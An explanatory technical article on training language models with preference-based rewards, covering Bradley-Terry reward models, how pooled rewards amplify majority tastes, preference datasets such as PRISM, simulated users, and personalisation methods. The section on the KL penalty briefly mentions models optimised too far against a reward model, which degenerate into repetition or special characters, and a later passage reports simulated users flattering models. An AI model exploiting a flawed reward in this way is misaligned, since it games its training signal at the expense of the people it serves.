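# Training language models with reward signals based on individual and group preferences

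## What a preference-based reward is and why one reward may not fit everyone

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices and gives each answer a score, called the reward. Training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. Most developers fit one reward to the combined choices of many people, which works as long as those people agree on what makes a good answer. Where people differ, some researchers instead fit a reward to a single user or build one for a particular group.

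The method suits tasks that have no single correct answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Readers can say which poem they prefer even though neither is the correct one. Lambert traces the modern method to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing agents on people's choices between clips of Atari play. Researchers applied it to language models in 2019. OpenAI's InstructGPT then established the process that ChatGPT followed: roughly 10,000 example answers to imitate, a reward model trained on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. By 2026, RLHF is one stage in a longer process. Developers also train models on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and use RLHF mostly for style and taste.

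### From choices to scores

The language model being trained is called the policy, written π, and it assigns a probability to every possible answer y to a prompt x. The data come as preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. A reward model r(x, y) is trained on these pairs to score any answer, including answers that nobody has compared. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number.

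The link between scores and choices is an assumption from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Under it, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 between the scores gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own.

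Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice they minimise the average of −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. A pair's loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that real choices can be circular, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. No set of scores can reproduce that pattern. Lambert treats the Bradley-Terry model as an approximation that often works well.

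### Training on the scores

Developers then train the policy to earn high rewards without moving far from its starting point, π_ref, which is normally a model that can already follow instructions. The quantity to maximise is:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term, the KL penalty, uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over answers drawn from π. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts weight on answers that π_ref would rarely give. A larger β keeps π closer to π_ref, and with no penalty the best policy gives the single top-scoring answer every time. The penalty is included because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Lambert describes models optimized too far for the score, which repeated themselves, switched languages or filled answers with special characters.

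The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is the average of r − β ln(π / π_ref). Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into −β times the average of ln(π / (π_ref · exp(r/β))). Dividing π_ref · exp(r/β) by its sum over all answers, Z(x), makes it a proper probability distribution, and leaves over a term, β ln Z(x), that the policy cannot affect. What remains is −β times a KL divergence, which is smallest when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore:

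π_best(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Training scales each answer's old probability up or down according to its reward. A reward 0.2 higher than a rival answer's multiplies an answer's odds against that rival by about 7.4 when β = 0.1, but only by 1.2 when β = 1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular, simpler method from 2023, inverts this formula to train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It is designed to reach the same optimum, so the argument below also applies to it.

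Work on personalisation uses "divergence" in two senses that are easy to confuse. The KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point, but an answer can also diverge from what a user prefers. A policy that has not moved has a KL divergence of zero and may still give long answers to someone who hates them. Moving it a long way could bring its answers closer to what that person prefers.

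### Sixty users against forty

Suppose 100 users each compare a short and a long answer to the same prompt, and 60 choose the short one. A developer fits a pooled reward, which scores each answer using many users' preferences but doesn't account for who is asking. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, proved that a sufficiently flexible reward model then predicts exactly the recorded share of choices, here 0.6. The short answer must score ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405 higher than the long one.

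If the starting policy gives each answer half the time and β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a short answer by exp(0.405/0.1), which is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. The trained policy then gives the short answer about 98% of the time, and the 40 users who wanted the long one get it about once in 59 requests. The penalty does little to prevent this shift, because moving from 50/50 to 98/2 raises the average reward by 0.196 and adds a penalty of only 0.061.

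Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved the general rule. If a share p of people prefer an answer, the trained policy gives it with probability proportional to π_ref · p^(1/β). They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so training raises the vote to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. From an even start, the rule gives these shares for the majority's answer:

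| β | 60 of 100 prefer it | 80 of 100 prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 99.9999% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | above 99.9999% |

The result also depends on the starting policy. If it gives the short answer only 10% of the time, training on the same votes at β = 0.1 raises the share to about 86%. An answer that the starting policy never gives stays at zero whatever people prefer, a case that *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls "preference collapse". These figures describe the optimum of a two-answer toy example. A real training run may stop short of that optimum, but the direction of the effect should be the same.

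How much this matters depends on why people disagree. A 60/40 split could come from 60 people who always want short answers and 40 who never do, or from 100 people who barely care and pick the short one six times in ten. The pooled record looks the same either way. In the second case, sharpening the majority's choice does little harm and may help because, like a vote, it cancels out random error. Slocum and colleagues make this point about their own training data, where raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons and much of the disagreement was probably noise. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise choices do not reveal hidden types of annotator if nobody recorded who chose what, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary to identify them.

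If the disagreement is real, the harm accumulates across preferences. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, also uses a 60/40 split, between users who prefer direct answers and users who prefer carefully qualified ones. Gârbacea observes that someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them in all three respects. If three such splits were independent, only 22% of users would be in the majority on all three.

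One remedy is to train the policy to give each kind of answer as often as people prefer it. Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two parts so that developers can control variety separately, and at one setting the policy gives short answers 60% of the time. In their experiments, the best results lay between that setting and standard training. This approach makes sense for contested questions, such as their example of how to reduce income inequality, where a reader may want to see the range of opinion. It helps less when a user wants a long answer. A policy that mixes answers 60/40 without information about the user gives people their preferred answer only 52% of the time, compared with almost 60% for a policy that nearly always gives short answers. No policy can exceed 60% in this example without information about the user, but one that has it could come close to 100%.

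### Personal, pooled and group rewards

A personal reward is a score r_u(x, y) that depends on the user u as well as on the prompt x and the answer y. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the aim as a separate policy for each user that maximises that user's expected reward, though in practice the policies usually share most or all of their parameters. In *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the formulas for the pooled and personal losses differ only in that the personal one gives the reward model information about the user.

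A user who picks the long answer nine times in ten has a personal reward gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, in favour of length. At β = 0.1, training on this reward makes long answers almost certain. The policy moves about as far from its starting point as it did under the pooled reward (a KL divergence of 0.69 against 0.61), but this time it moves towards what the user likes. Training still sharpens the preference, so the policy almost never gives the short answer that the user prefers one time in ten.

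Li and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 on summaries of Reddit posts. They took ten annotators and relabelled the data as if seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. Ordinary DPO produced longer summaries than the starting model for everyone. The personalised version wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the other three, although no summary in the training data was empty. The researchers count this as correct, because always preferring the shorter text implies a reward that keeps rising as length falls to zero. Few real readers would agree, and the result is an early warning that a reward fitted to someone's choices can favour text far more extreme than anything they would choose.

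A group reward, like a pooled reward, is a single score, but it is meant to serve several people who differ, such as a household that shares an assistant. Its builder uses an explicit rule to weigh them against each other. A pooled reward also weights people, but the weights depend on how much data each person provides, so a user who records ten comparisons counts ten times as much as a user who records one. Both differ from what *Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) calls persona-level personalisation, which sorts users into types and treats everyone of a type alike. This helps when each person has left too little data to learn from.

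### When a prompt is enough

A simpler alternative to a personal reward is to put the user's wishes in the prompt. A user who types "explain this in detail" changes the prompt x, and even a pooled reward can score long answers higher for a prompt like that. When people can state their wishes in a sentence, a personal reward takes extra work and adds little benefit. It also adds little for factual accuracy or safety, where users mostly want the same thing.

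One argument for a personal reward is that people's choices show wishes they cannot fully put into words. Li and colleagues compared their trained model, which was given only past choices, with a model whose prompt stated the user's true preference. GPT-4 judged the trained model better in 70% of comparisons on average, ranging from 48% to 90% across six simulated users. These were 7-billion-parameter models from 2024, and newer models follow written instructions much better, so the margin is now mainly of historical interest.

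Reward models make poor use of a user's past choices when these are pasted into the prompt. Wang and colleagues swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the examples, which describes a user with the opposite tastes, yet the reward models kept 85.95% of their originally correct predictions. Adding the examples had raised training accuracy on one dataset from 48% to 97%, so the models were not ignoring them. The researchers suspect that the models relied on other clues, such as the topics of earlier questions.

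Recent evidence also suggests that identifying an answer that suits a user is harder than writing one. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports that when an ordinary model drafts several answers, some already suit the user well, but using general-purpose reward models to choose among them captures only a small part of the possible gain. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models predict individual preferences. Even the best frontier model, Gemini-3-Flash, did not exceed 76% accuracy in any domain. Larger size did not always improve accuracy, as one 20-billion-parameter reward model did worse than the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family in all three domains.

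However, Xie and colleagues note that a single user's interactions often provide too little data to learn much from, and in some tests plain prompting has beaten personal rewards. Gârbacea recommends using both, with prompts for the user's current needs and training for lasting preferences. A personal reward is most likely to be worthwhile for someone who uses a system often, gives plenty of feedback and has steady preferences that are hard to describe.

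## Collecting evidence of what a person prefers

Developers can ask a user to judge particular answers, ask what the user wants in general, or study what the user writes and does. The table compares six kinds of evidence. The amounts in it are typical of research datasets and chatbots, but vary widely between systems.

| Evidence | Cost | Amount per user | Typical bias | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
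| Preference pairs | Time to read two answers | Dozens | Towards long and assertive answers | How strong the preference is, or a wish that neither answer meets |
| Ratings | More thought per answer than a pair | Dozens | People use the scale differently | Whether one person's 80 equals another's, or the reason for a score |
| Stated wishes | A few minutes, usually once | A few sentences | Towards ideals and socially acceptable answers | Tastes the user cannot describe, or how they trade one wish against another |
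| The user's own writing | Almost no money, but a loss of privacy | From nothing to years of chats | One-off tasks look like lasting traits | Whether the user wants answers that resemble their own writing |
| Edits and corrections | Work for the user | Few, except in writing tools | Towards faults that are easy to fix | Faults the user tolerates, or why they abandoned an answer |
| Reactions such as a thumbs-up | Almost nothing | Many chances, few clicks | Towards immediate pleasure and users who like to click | The reason, or what a better answer would look like |

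Ratings carry more information than a simple choice. Someone who scores four answers 90, 85, 40 and 10 has ranked all six pairs and shown that the top two are close. Picking only a favourite settles three of those pairs and leaves the order of the other answers unknown. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes this limitation in one widely used dataset. Comparisons are easier to make, but *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) warns that they tend to favour assertive answers and hide finer differences of opinion.

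The way researchers measure preferences also changes the result. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models side by side and recorded their preferences in several ways. Participants ranked their highest-rated model first in only 69% of cases. Behavioural signals, such as which model people spoke to first or how much they typed, matched their explicit preferences only 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% for picking at random. These signals are not the same as a thumbs-up, but the weak match suggests caution about treating engagement as approval.

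Participants also found methods that use explicit judgements or stated wishes more acceptable than methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits. The average ratings were 74 and 53 on a 100-point scale.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

All 530 participants had contributed two years earlier to PRISM, a dataset that links people's ratings to detailed profiles. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the crowdworking site Prolific. The British and American samples, of 300 people each, roughly matched the census on age, sex and ethnicity. Participants first described how they wanted an AI to behave. They then held up to six conversations, two on any subject, two about their values and two on something controversial.

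Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a hidden score from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the model the participant rated highest, which gave two answers to each later message. Participants gave 68,371 ratings, or about 46 each. They were paid £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so each rating cost about 23p, including the time spent on the survey.

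Participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, giving these qualities average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were much more divided on whether a model should reflect their values, with an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. No model suited everyone, and Americans would pick the most popular one 45% of the time if they saw it alongside three others chosen at random. This figure reflects differences in subject as well as taste, because participants wrote their own prompts.

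The Community Alignment dataset makes disagreement easier to measure, because at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) hired annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, at $28 to $90 an hour. The February 2026 version of the dataset contains 233,319 choices by 3,603 people, who each time picked their favourite of four answers. The median annotator made 67 choices, compared with 19 in PRISM. Annotators gave reasons for 44% of the choices, and two-thirds of the choices are in languages other than English. Annotators over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software, and the full sample is younger and more educated than the researchers intended.

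In a companion survey, YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries, and each chose between answers to 20 everyday prompts. Some prompts offered a choice between answers leaning towards traditional or secular values, and others between answers favouring economic and physical security or self-expression. Most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but in every country a substantial number leaned clearly in each direction. Differences between countries were small by comparison, so where someone lives would be a poor guide to which of these answers they prefer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats people's recorded judgements as better evidence than identity labels, and adds that repeated judgements help distinguish disagreement between people from change in one person's judgements.

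The survey also showed that the usual way of collecting choices can leave out answers people would prefer. Only 15% of typical sets of four model answers included at least one that expressed traditional values. To measure the effect, Zhang, Milli and colleagues replaced the human choices in PRISM with those of an automated judge that always favored traditional values, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them with DPO. The judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 56% of the time. When the researchers instead had one model write four answers expressing diverse values for each prompt, the same training raised the figure to 81%. The judge used the same criterion both times, so the improvement came from the more diverse answers.

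Community Alignment uses this technique. Its choices also show little bias towards agreement. In the English portion, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the chosen answer was more agreeable than a rejected one in 16.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 15.7%. However, answers that differ in values may still be similar in length, tone or detail. Choosing informative questions for a particular user is a separate problem.

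### What happens when people judge personalised answers

Both datasets record what people thought of answers to their own prompts or to prompts that many people shared. Neither tests whether a system can learn about someone from old conversations and use that knowledge well. Zhang, Liu and August (2026) studied this in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, using 550 real conversations from 50 users. They divided the task into three steps and had human annotators check each one.

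The first step was to extract lasting facts and preferences from a user's conversations. Annotators rejected or doubted an additional 22% of the extracted attributes when the conversations were real rather than synthetic. Over half of the doubtful cases were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that someone was learning French. In another case, the model credited the user with five years of marketing experience that came from a fictional cover letter. In a small test on 250 attributes, a classifier flagged unsupported claims and the original model revised them, which raised the acceptance rate from 58% to above 90%.

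In the second step, three annotators and five language models decided which attributes should affect the answer to a new prompt. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators averaged 0.43. Each marked about 20% of attributes as relevant, so two of them would agree 68% of the time by chance, and a κ of 0.43 corresponds to agreement on about 82% of the attributes. The language models agreed more with one another (0.60) than with people (0.30), and marked 40–60% of attributes as relevant. One small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question. Training that model on the human labels raised its precision, the share of its selections that people also considered relevant, from 27% to 61%.

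The third step compared personalised answers with generic ones. The models received only attributes that most annotators had judged relevant, yet annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than the generic ones. The best models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored only slightly above neutral. Several of the models also gave higher scores to answers that explicitly mentioned the user, for example by starting with "Given your interest in machine learning", but human annotators were almost indifferent to such remarks.

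The annotators, selected through pilot rounds, agreed only modestly about these answers, with a weighted κ of 0.31 and a rank correlation of 0.325. Reward models trained on their ratings reached a correlation of about 0.3 with human ratings, and the best language-model judge reached about 0.37. Disagreement among annotators limits how high these correlations can go, but the limit is probably higher than 0.3. If three annotators correlate at 0.325, the Spearman-Brown formula gives their average rating a reliability of about 0.59. A perfect predictor of their shared opinion could then reach a correlation of about 0.77, the square root of 0.59. Larger models and more data might narrow the gap, since the reward models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters and the study collected only 1,101 ratings of this kind.

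### Why a third party's judgement differs from the user's

None of these annotators was the user the answer was personalised for. An outsider can check whether an answer fits a description of the user, but only the user knows whether the description is right and whether it matters today. For example, if a user once asked for nut-free recipes because a guest was coming, an annotator may approve of a dessert without nuts when the user would have liked almond cake.

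Outsiders also struggle to read states of mind. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared outsiders' labels for the emotions in texts with the writers' own labels. Both human annotators and language models made substantial errors, although the models did better in nearly every comparison. Human annotators did better when they were demographically similar to the writer. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators compared answers to coding questions from the viewpoint of an invented user. They found the work exhausting and sometimes skimmed. On 24 personalised items, they agreed 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance, though such a small sample gives only a rough estimate.

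Asking users whether an answer feels personalised only partly solves the problem. In 79% of PRISM-X trials, people preferred the answer they found most personalised. A user who calls an answer "personalised" may mostly mean that they like it, whereas a third party means that it matches a profile.

### Simulated users

Many researchers replace users with a language model that plays a person described in a written profile. *COPE* (2026) gives practical reasons for this. Its method updates a representation of each user over 51 interactions, so a study with many real people would be expensive and need careful privacy protection. Simulated users also allow an experiment to be repeated under identical conditions, and their feedback is more consistent than real people's. That consistency also makes their preferences easier to learn than a real person's, because the profile that produces the feedback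 is complete and fixed.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues tested how well such a substitute works by giving GPT-4o each participant's profile and rerunning the experiment. Across all participants, the simulated rankings of the four models correlated almost perfectly with the human ones, but they were much less accurate for individuals. When GPT-4o read a participant's actual conversations, it identified that person's favourite model 40% of the time. When it held its own conversations, the figure fell to 32%, not far above the 25% expected by chance and well below the 69% consistency of the participants themselves. A simulator can therefore help to decide which model is more popular, but it provides little of the information about individual preferences that a personal reward needs.

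The simulated users also behaved differently from real ones, flattering the models, writing polished messages and favouring generic policy debates over subjects such as abortion or current events. Those that held their own conversations ranked the first model listed as best 45% of the time and the last model only 7% of the time, although the order was random. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that simulated users were too cooperative and gave more positive feedback than real ones, so the assistants they tested appeared more successful.

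An apparently harmless detail in a profile can distort the evidence. In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that when profiles described simulated users of a recommender system as highly active, those users accepted items they should have disliked.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and better simulators exist. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports that improved profiles raised one simulator's score for human-like behaviour from 56 to 71, compared with 88 for real people. However, a simulator could write like a particular person and still fail to predict which answer that person would choose.

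### Immediate choices, stated wishes and considered views

Real users can also give conflicting evidence about their preferences. A student learning to program might choose the answer with finished code, write in their profile that they want hints, and wish after an exam that the assistant had made them do more of the work. A reward trained on the student's choices would teach the policy to provide finished code.

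Stated preferences are fairly stable. Two years after PRISM, 92% of returning participants agreed that their original description of a good AI still reflected their preferences. Yet these descriptions predict choices poorly. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed PRISM and found that personal information improved the prediction of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger pooled model improved it by 1.11 points. Length, formatting and refusals, which the survey had not asked about, were at least as closely related to ratings as the qualities it had asked about. Almost everyone wants factual answers, so stating that preference does little to distinguish one user from another. The weak predictions therefore do not show that people were wrong about their priorities.

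In the experiments of *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people communicated their preferences to an AI more accurately by making choices than by writing instructions, and they often failed to recognise which method worked better for them. But choices are also imperfect evidence of preferences. In PRISM-X, each extra 100 characters in an opening answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose it. This may partly reflect a real preference for detail and partly a quick impression that longer answers are better.

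*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) explains that quick judgements tend to rely on cues such as fluency, while later ones can reflect what happened when the person acted on the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses the term "reflective endorsement" for how much someone still supports a course of events when they look back on it. Their endorsement depends on when they look back. The student, for example, may resent hints the night before a deadline and be grateful for them a month later.

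Returning to users after weeks or months is expensive, so some researchers try to prompt people to reflect as they choose. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 198 people compared pairs of answers to personal questions. One group had to choose the answer they would want if they wished to "reason about the situation yourself and develop your own interpretation". *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a guided conversation with a language model to help people work out their preferences. Both methods can draw out a more considered opinion, but they miss regret about consequences that have not yet happened. Asking people months later can capture that regret, although by then the assistant may have influenced what they want.

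## Fitting a numerical reward function to one user

A reward model trained only on one person's choices needs more choices than most people will ever make. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, found that such a model needed over 500 preference pairs from the user to reach its full accuracy. Even the paid annotators in Community Alignment typically made far fewer choices. Researchers address this shortage by first learning from many users which differences between answers people care about. They then use a new user's few choices only to estimate that person's preferences on those differences.

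### Two features and two users

The simplest version describes every answer with a short list of numbers, its features φ(x, y), and every user with a list of weights of the same length, w_u. The personal reward multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

All users share the features, and only the weights are personal. Suppose that there are two features, brevity and warmth. Answer A is short and rather cool, with features (0.8, 0.2). Answer B is longer and friendlier, with features (0.3, 0.9). The Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between their rewards into a probability:

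| User's weights | Reward of A | Reward of B | Gap | Chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1): likes brevity, dislikes some warmth | 1.4 | −0.3 | 1.7 | 85% |
| (−1, 2): likes warmth and longer answers | −0.4 | 1.5 | −1.9 | 13% |

Averaging the two users' weights gives (0.5, 0.5) and a gap of −0.1, so a reward based on the average would predict a 48% chance for both users, even though each user's choices are fairly predictable.

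If the weight on brevity is positive, a weighted sum always scores a shorter text higher, other things being equal, which is why Li and colleagues' model wrote empty summaries. A learned feature can be any function of the text, so it could be highest at a moderate length, but that length would then be the same for every user.

### Learning the features from many users

Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, learns features from users' choices, so nobody has to choose features such as brevity and warmth in advance. It starts with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers, and each cell records which answer the user chose. If people's tastes differ in only a few ways, a few numbers per user and per pair can reproduce most of the table. One of their datasets has 84 users and 100 pairs, or 8,400 cells. With eight features, PReF approximates those cells using 672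 user weights (eight per user) and 800 feature differences (eight per pair).

The researchers first use singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to find the patterns that account for most of the table, which gives rough weights and features. They then train a small language model to output those features from the text, so that it can also score answers nobody has judged. Finally, they adjust this model and the weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The first step matters because weights and features multiply each other, and joint fitting from a random start can settle on a poor solution. Without the first step, results varied much more from one training run to the next.

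The learned features need not match any everyday word. The first user's reward, 2 × brevity − warmth, is identical to 0.5 × (brevity + warmth) + 1.5 × (brevity − warmth), so the data cannot show which pair is the "real" one. Doubling every feature and halving every weight also leaves the reward unchanged. PReF fixes the scale by penalizing large weights. To interpret each feature, the researchers showed GPT-4 the answers at its two extremes and asked how they differed. GPT-4's labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to traits the researchers had built into the data.

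More features can describe finer differences in taste, but each one adds a weight to estimate. With 40 answers per user, accuracy improved little beyond six features. PReF also needs several people to judge the same pairs, but PRISM's participants each wrote their own prompts. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o play PRISM's participants and judge shared pairs, with about 50 simulated judgements for each. Community Alignment, a later dataset, has overlapping judgements from real people.

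Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, used the same weighted sum with two main differences. They kept an existing reward model frozen and trained only a layer on top of its internal representation of each answer, a list of 4,096 numbers. They also averaged the loss within each user before summing across users, so that people who recorded more choices did not count for more.

LoRe's weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, so each user's reward function is a weighted average of the basic reward functions. This rules out the weights (2, −1) and (−1, 2). With brevity and warmth as the basic functions, the predicted chance of preferring A would always be between 33% and 62%. LoRe can still represent the two users, but only if it learns other basic functions, such as one that rewards brevity strongly and penalises warmth.

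### Estimating a new user's weights

For a new user, both methods hold the features fixed and fit only the weights. Write d for the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. PReF minimises:

sum over the user's pairs of −ln σ(w · d) + (λ/2) · ‖w‖²

The first term is the usual preference loss, and the second penalizes the squared length of the weight list, with strength λ. With the features fixed, this is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution that a computer finds almost instantly.

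Suppose a new user's only choice so far is A over B, so d = (0.5, −0.7). Without the penalty, the weights would grow forever, because larger weights in that direction make the recorded choice more probable. With λ = 0.1, the best weights are about (0.97, −1.35), which predict an 81% chance that the user would choose A again. These weights also suggest that the user dislikes warmth more than they like brevity, but one choice can't show which matters more. The warmth weight is larger in size only because the two answers differ more in warmth. If the user's true weights are (2, −1), the fit has the correct signs but wrongly ranks warmth as more important than brevity.

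### Choosing the next question

Comparing a brief, warm answer with a long, cool one would help show whether brevity or warmth matters more to the user, whereas a second pair like the first would help little. A user who mainly wants brevity would choose the brief answer, and one who mainly dislikes warmth would choose the cool one.

PReF finds such questions by calculation. It keeps a matrix H that records how much the user's answers have revealed about each combination of features:

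H = sum of p(1 − p) · d dᵀ + λI

Here p is the predicted probability of the user's choice, and I is the identity matrix. A candidate question with feature difference d gets the uncertainty score √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), and PReF asks the question with the highest score. In the example, repeating the first question would score 1.85. A question comparing a brief, warm answer with a long, cool one has a difference of (0.7, 0.5) and would score 2.72. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50%, so choices the model could already predict count as weaker evidence than uncertain ones.

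The best feature difference may not match any existing pair of answers, so the full method generates a new pair to match it. In tests with simulated users, 15 questions chosen by uncertainty gave the same accuracy as more than 40 chosen at random.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, used a related rule. They chose the set of questions whose answers should most narrow the range of plausible users. A question that all plausible users would answer alike has no value under this rule. The rule halved the number of questions needed in a simulated control task, and the researchers only suggest that it could carry over to language models.

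Both rules treat every question as equally easy to answer. But a user may find a pair that is ideal for the calculation confusing or dull, and a careless answer would make the fitted reward function less accurate.

### What ten and fifteen answers achieved

PReF's main result is that ten choices from a user are enough to personalise a model. On the PRISM data with simulated users, personalised answers beat the unmodified model's answers 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten. With prompts that the participants had written themselves, the figure was 61.9%. GPT-4o made the choices and judged the results using each participant's profile, so the experiment shows that PReF can quickly learn how GPT-4o interprets a profile. In Kirk and colleagues' later study, GPT-4o predicted individual participants' preferences poorly, so these figures may be weak evidence of what the PRISM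 participants themselves would prefer.

A smaller study tested PReF on 28 human volunteers, using features learned entirely from simulated users. The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each saw 30 prompts with two answers apiece and picked the better answer or neither. PReF chose the first 15 questions and used the replies to estimate the volunteer's weights. The last 15 tested the fitted reward, and the volunteers did not know that the purpose had changed. Each test question paired GPT-4o's default answer with a revision. To make the revision, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the default in many styles, such as formal and humorous, and kept the version that the volunteer's fitted reward scored highest.

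Volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. The test used 15 answers per person, so it does not confirm the ten-answer figure. Some volunteers chose the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. The researchers suggest that their small set of style features contained nothing that the indifferent volunteers cared about.

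The study also doesn't show how much of the gain came from personalisation. If most volunteers liked the same change, such as a more engaging tone, a single revised style could also have beaten the default. The study could have tested this by showing each volunteer some answers fitted to a different volunteer.

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on choices that real people had already made. On Reddit summaries, LoRe used 50 choices from each of 20 new users to predict their other choices with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 60.0% for a pooled reward. On PRISM, with about four choices per new user, LoRe reached 71.0% and the pooled reward 61.0%, but a later team that reran LoRe got 63.1%, slightly below that team's pooled model. LoRe did best on simulated users, with about 93% accuracy after nine choices, compared with 86% for the pooled reward. The researchers had simulated those users' preferences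 as weighted blends of ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes.

### Placing a new user among known ones

Variational preference learning, the method of Poddar and colleagues, replaces the fitted weights with a hidden vector z that stands for the user. A neural network called an encoder reads a few of the user's choices and outputs a probability distribution over z. The reward model then scores answers with z as an extra input, so the reward need not be a weighted sum. Training maximises:

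average of ln P(choice | z) − KL(distribution given the user's answers ‖ prior)

The prior is the distribution of z before the user has answered anything. The KL term keeps the estimate close to the prior unless the user's answers are evidence for a different estimate. The model doesn't need to be fitted to each new user, since one pass through the encoder produces their distribution.

Poddar and colleagues tested the method on two types of simulated user, one that always chose the more helpful answer and one that always chose the more honest one. After two to eight answers from a user, the method predicted 76% of choices, compared with 47% for a pooled reward. They had removed the pairs on which the two types agreed, so a pooled reward could hardly do better than chance. When they flipped half of the answers at random, which left no information about the user, the method's accuracy fell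 only to the pooled reward's level. They describe the lack of large, realistic datasets as a key limitation. The method also assumes that new users will answer questions from a fixed survey.

The researchers noticed that scores fitted to different users can have very different scales, so a policy trained on all of them at once may learn mostly from the users with the largest scores. To avoid this, they replaced each raw score with the average probability that the user would prefer the answer to others in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1.

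*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) gives each user an ideal point in a learned space and scores answers higher the closer they are to it. An answer can therefore be too short or too long, so the method can represent someone who wants medium-length answers, which a weighted sum cannot. Each user's ideal point is a blend of a few prototypes that all users share. If the prototypes sit at (1, 0) for pure brevity and (0, 1) for pure warmth, an even blend puts the user at (0.5, 0.5). The squared distances to answers A and B are then 0.18 and 0.20, so this user would slightly prefer A.

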